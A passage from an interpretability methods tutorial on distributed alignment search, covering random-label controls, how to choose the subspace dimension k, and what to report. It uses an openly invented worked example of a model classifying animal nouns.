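The first column uses the better of two distance measures that Chandak and Yun tried. The other measure reached 14.1% in the last row. Splitting the data helps against rare large values, but 8.2% is still about 16 times the intended rate. Splitting also makes weak structure harder to find. With as many coordinates as examples, a direction must have more than 2.4 times the noise variance to show up in both halves, but only more than twice to show up in the full sample.

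The method uses no labels, so it can discard a direction that matters for the concept but varies little, and keep one that tracks sentence length. A researcher could adapt the method to DAS by training one rotation on each half of the data and comparing the overlap of the two subspaces with k/d. The false-positive rates in the table would not apply to trained rotations. Agreement between the two subspaces would be evidence against an accidental fit, but not against an unused route, which comes from the network's weights and could appear in both halves.

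### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a language model reads a sentence and answers whether its noun names an animal. The hypothesis is that a single yes-or-no variable determines the answer, so a swap should make the model give the correct answer for the source sentence. The activation has 768 coordinates. The researcher trains DAS at one layer on 20,000 pairs of sentences built from 2,000 nouns, then tests it on 2,000 new pairs with the same nouns. Both answers are equally common.

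For the control, the researcher randomly labels each noun yes or no and uses that label wherever the noun occurs. The researcher then trains a new rotation at each k to make the network answer with the source noun's random label.

| k | Held-out IIA | Control | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 256 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.23 |

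Whole-state patching scores 0.90. The margin over the control is largest at k = 4. With 2,000 test pairs, each margin has a standard error of a little over 0.01, so the lead of k = 4 over k = 16 could be chance, but its leads over k = 1 and k = 256 are too large to be chance. I would choose k = 4 over k = 16 because the search then has 3,056 free parameters instead of 12,032.

The highest score, 0.93 at k = 256, calls for caution because it exceeds the whole-state score of 0.90. The whole-state score is the network's own accuracy on the sources, so the learned swap makes the network more accurate than it is by itself. This could be harmless if the whole state also copies details that cause errors. But the control shows that a map of this size can memorise nouns. If the map has memorised some nouns and is at chance on the rest, a score of 0.70 means that it has memorised 40% of them. That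 could also repair 40% of the network's errors, which would raise 0.90 to 0.94. The DAS training objective can also push a swap's effect beyond that of the whole state.

Testing on new nouns would help separate these explanations. The control score would have to fall to about 0.50, and the 0.93 score would also fall if it depended on memorised nouns.

Shuffling the predicted answer separately for each pair would have hidden the problem. A noun's answer would then vary from pair to pair, so memorising it would not help on new pairs. The control would score about 0.50 at every k, because an independent coin flip would match the patched network's answer half the time. The margins would be 0.31, 0.38, 0.40 and 0.43, making k = 256 look best.

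Shuffling individual labels does reveal memorisation when the researcher scores the map on its training examples, as Pimentel and colleagues do.

### What to report

The last column fills in the report for the invented example.

| Item | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Representation width, d | Coordinates in the activation, with the layer and token position | 768, layer 8, at the noun |
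| Subspace dimension, k | Every value tried and the rule for choosing one | 1, 4, 16 and 256; chose 4 for its margin over the control |
| Number of examples, n | Training and test examples, and how many distinct items they contain | 20,000 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs from 2,000 nouns |
| Settings tried | The type of map and all layers, positions and seeds, including failures | One rotation per k, with layer, position and seed fixed in advance |
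| Null curve | The control score at every k, and whether the map was retrained | 0.51, 0.52, 0.56 and 0.70, retrained each time |
| Whole-state score | The result of replacing the entire activation | 0.90 |
| Splits | What the training and test sets have in common | New pairs, same nouns |
| Claim | The narrowest statement that the results support | Swapping four dimensions gives the predicted answer in 88% of new pairs with familiar nouns |

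If the researcher used the test set to choose k, the chosen value needs a final score on fresh data.

The results a researcher needs depend on the claim. A held-out probe score well above its control supports the claim that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form. An IIA well above the control at the same k supports the claim that swapping the subspace steers the output. To claim that the network normally uses the subspace, a researcher also needs evidence about the path from the subspace to the output, for example that later components read the same direction. The claim that a variable occupies exactly k dimensions is even harder to support. It requires showing that smaller subspaces fail even with ample data and a well-tuned search, and that larger ones improve the result no more than they improve the control.
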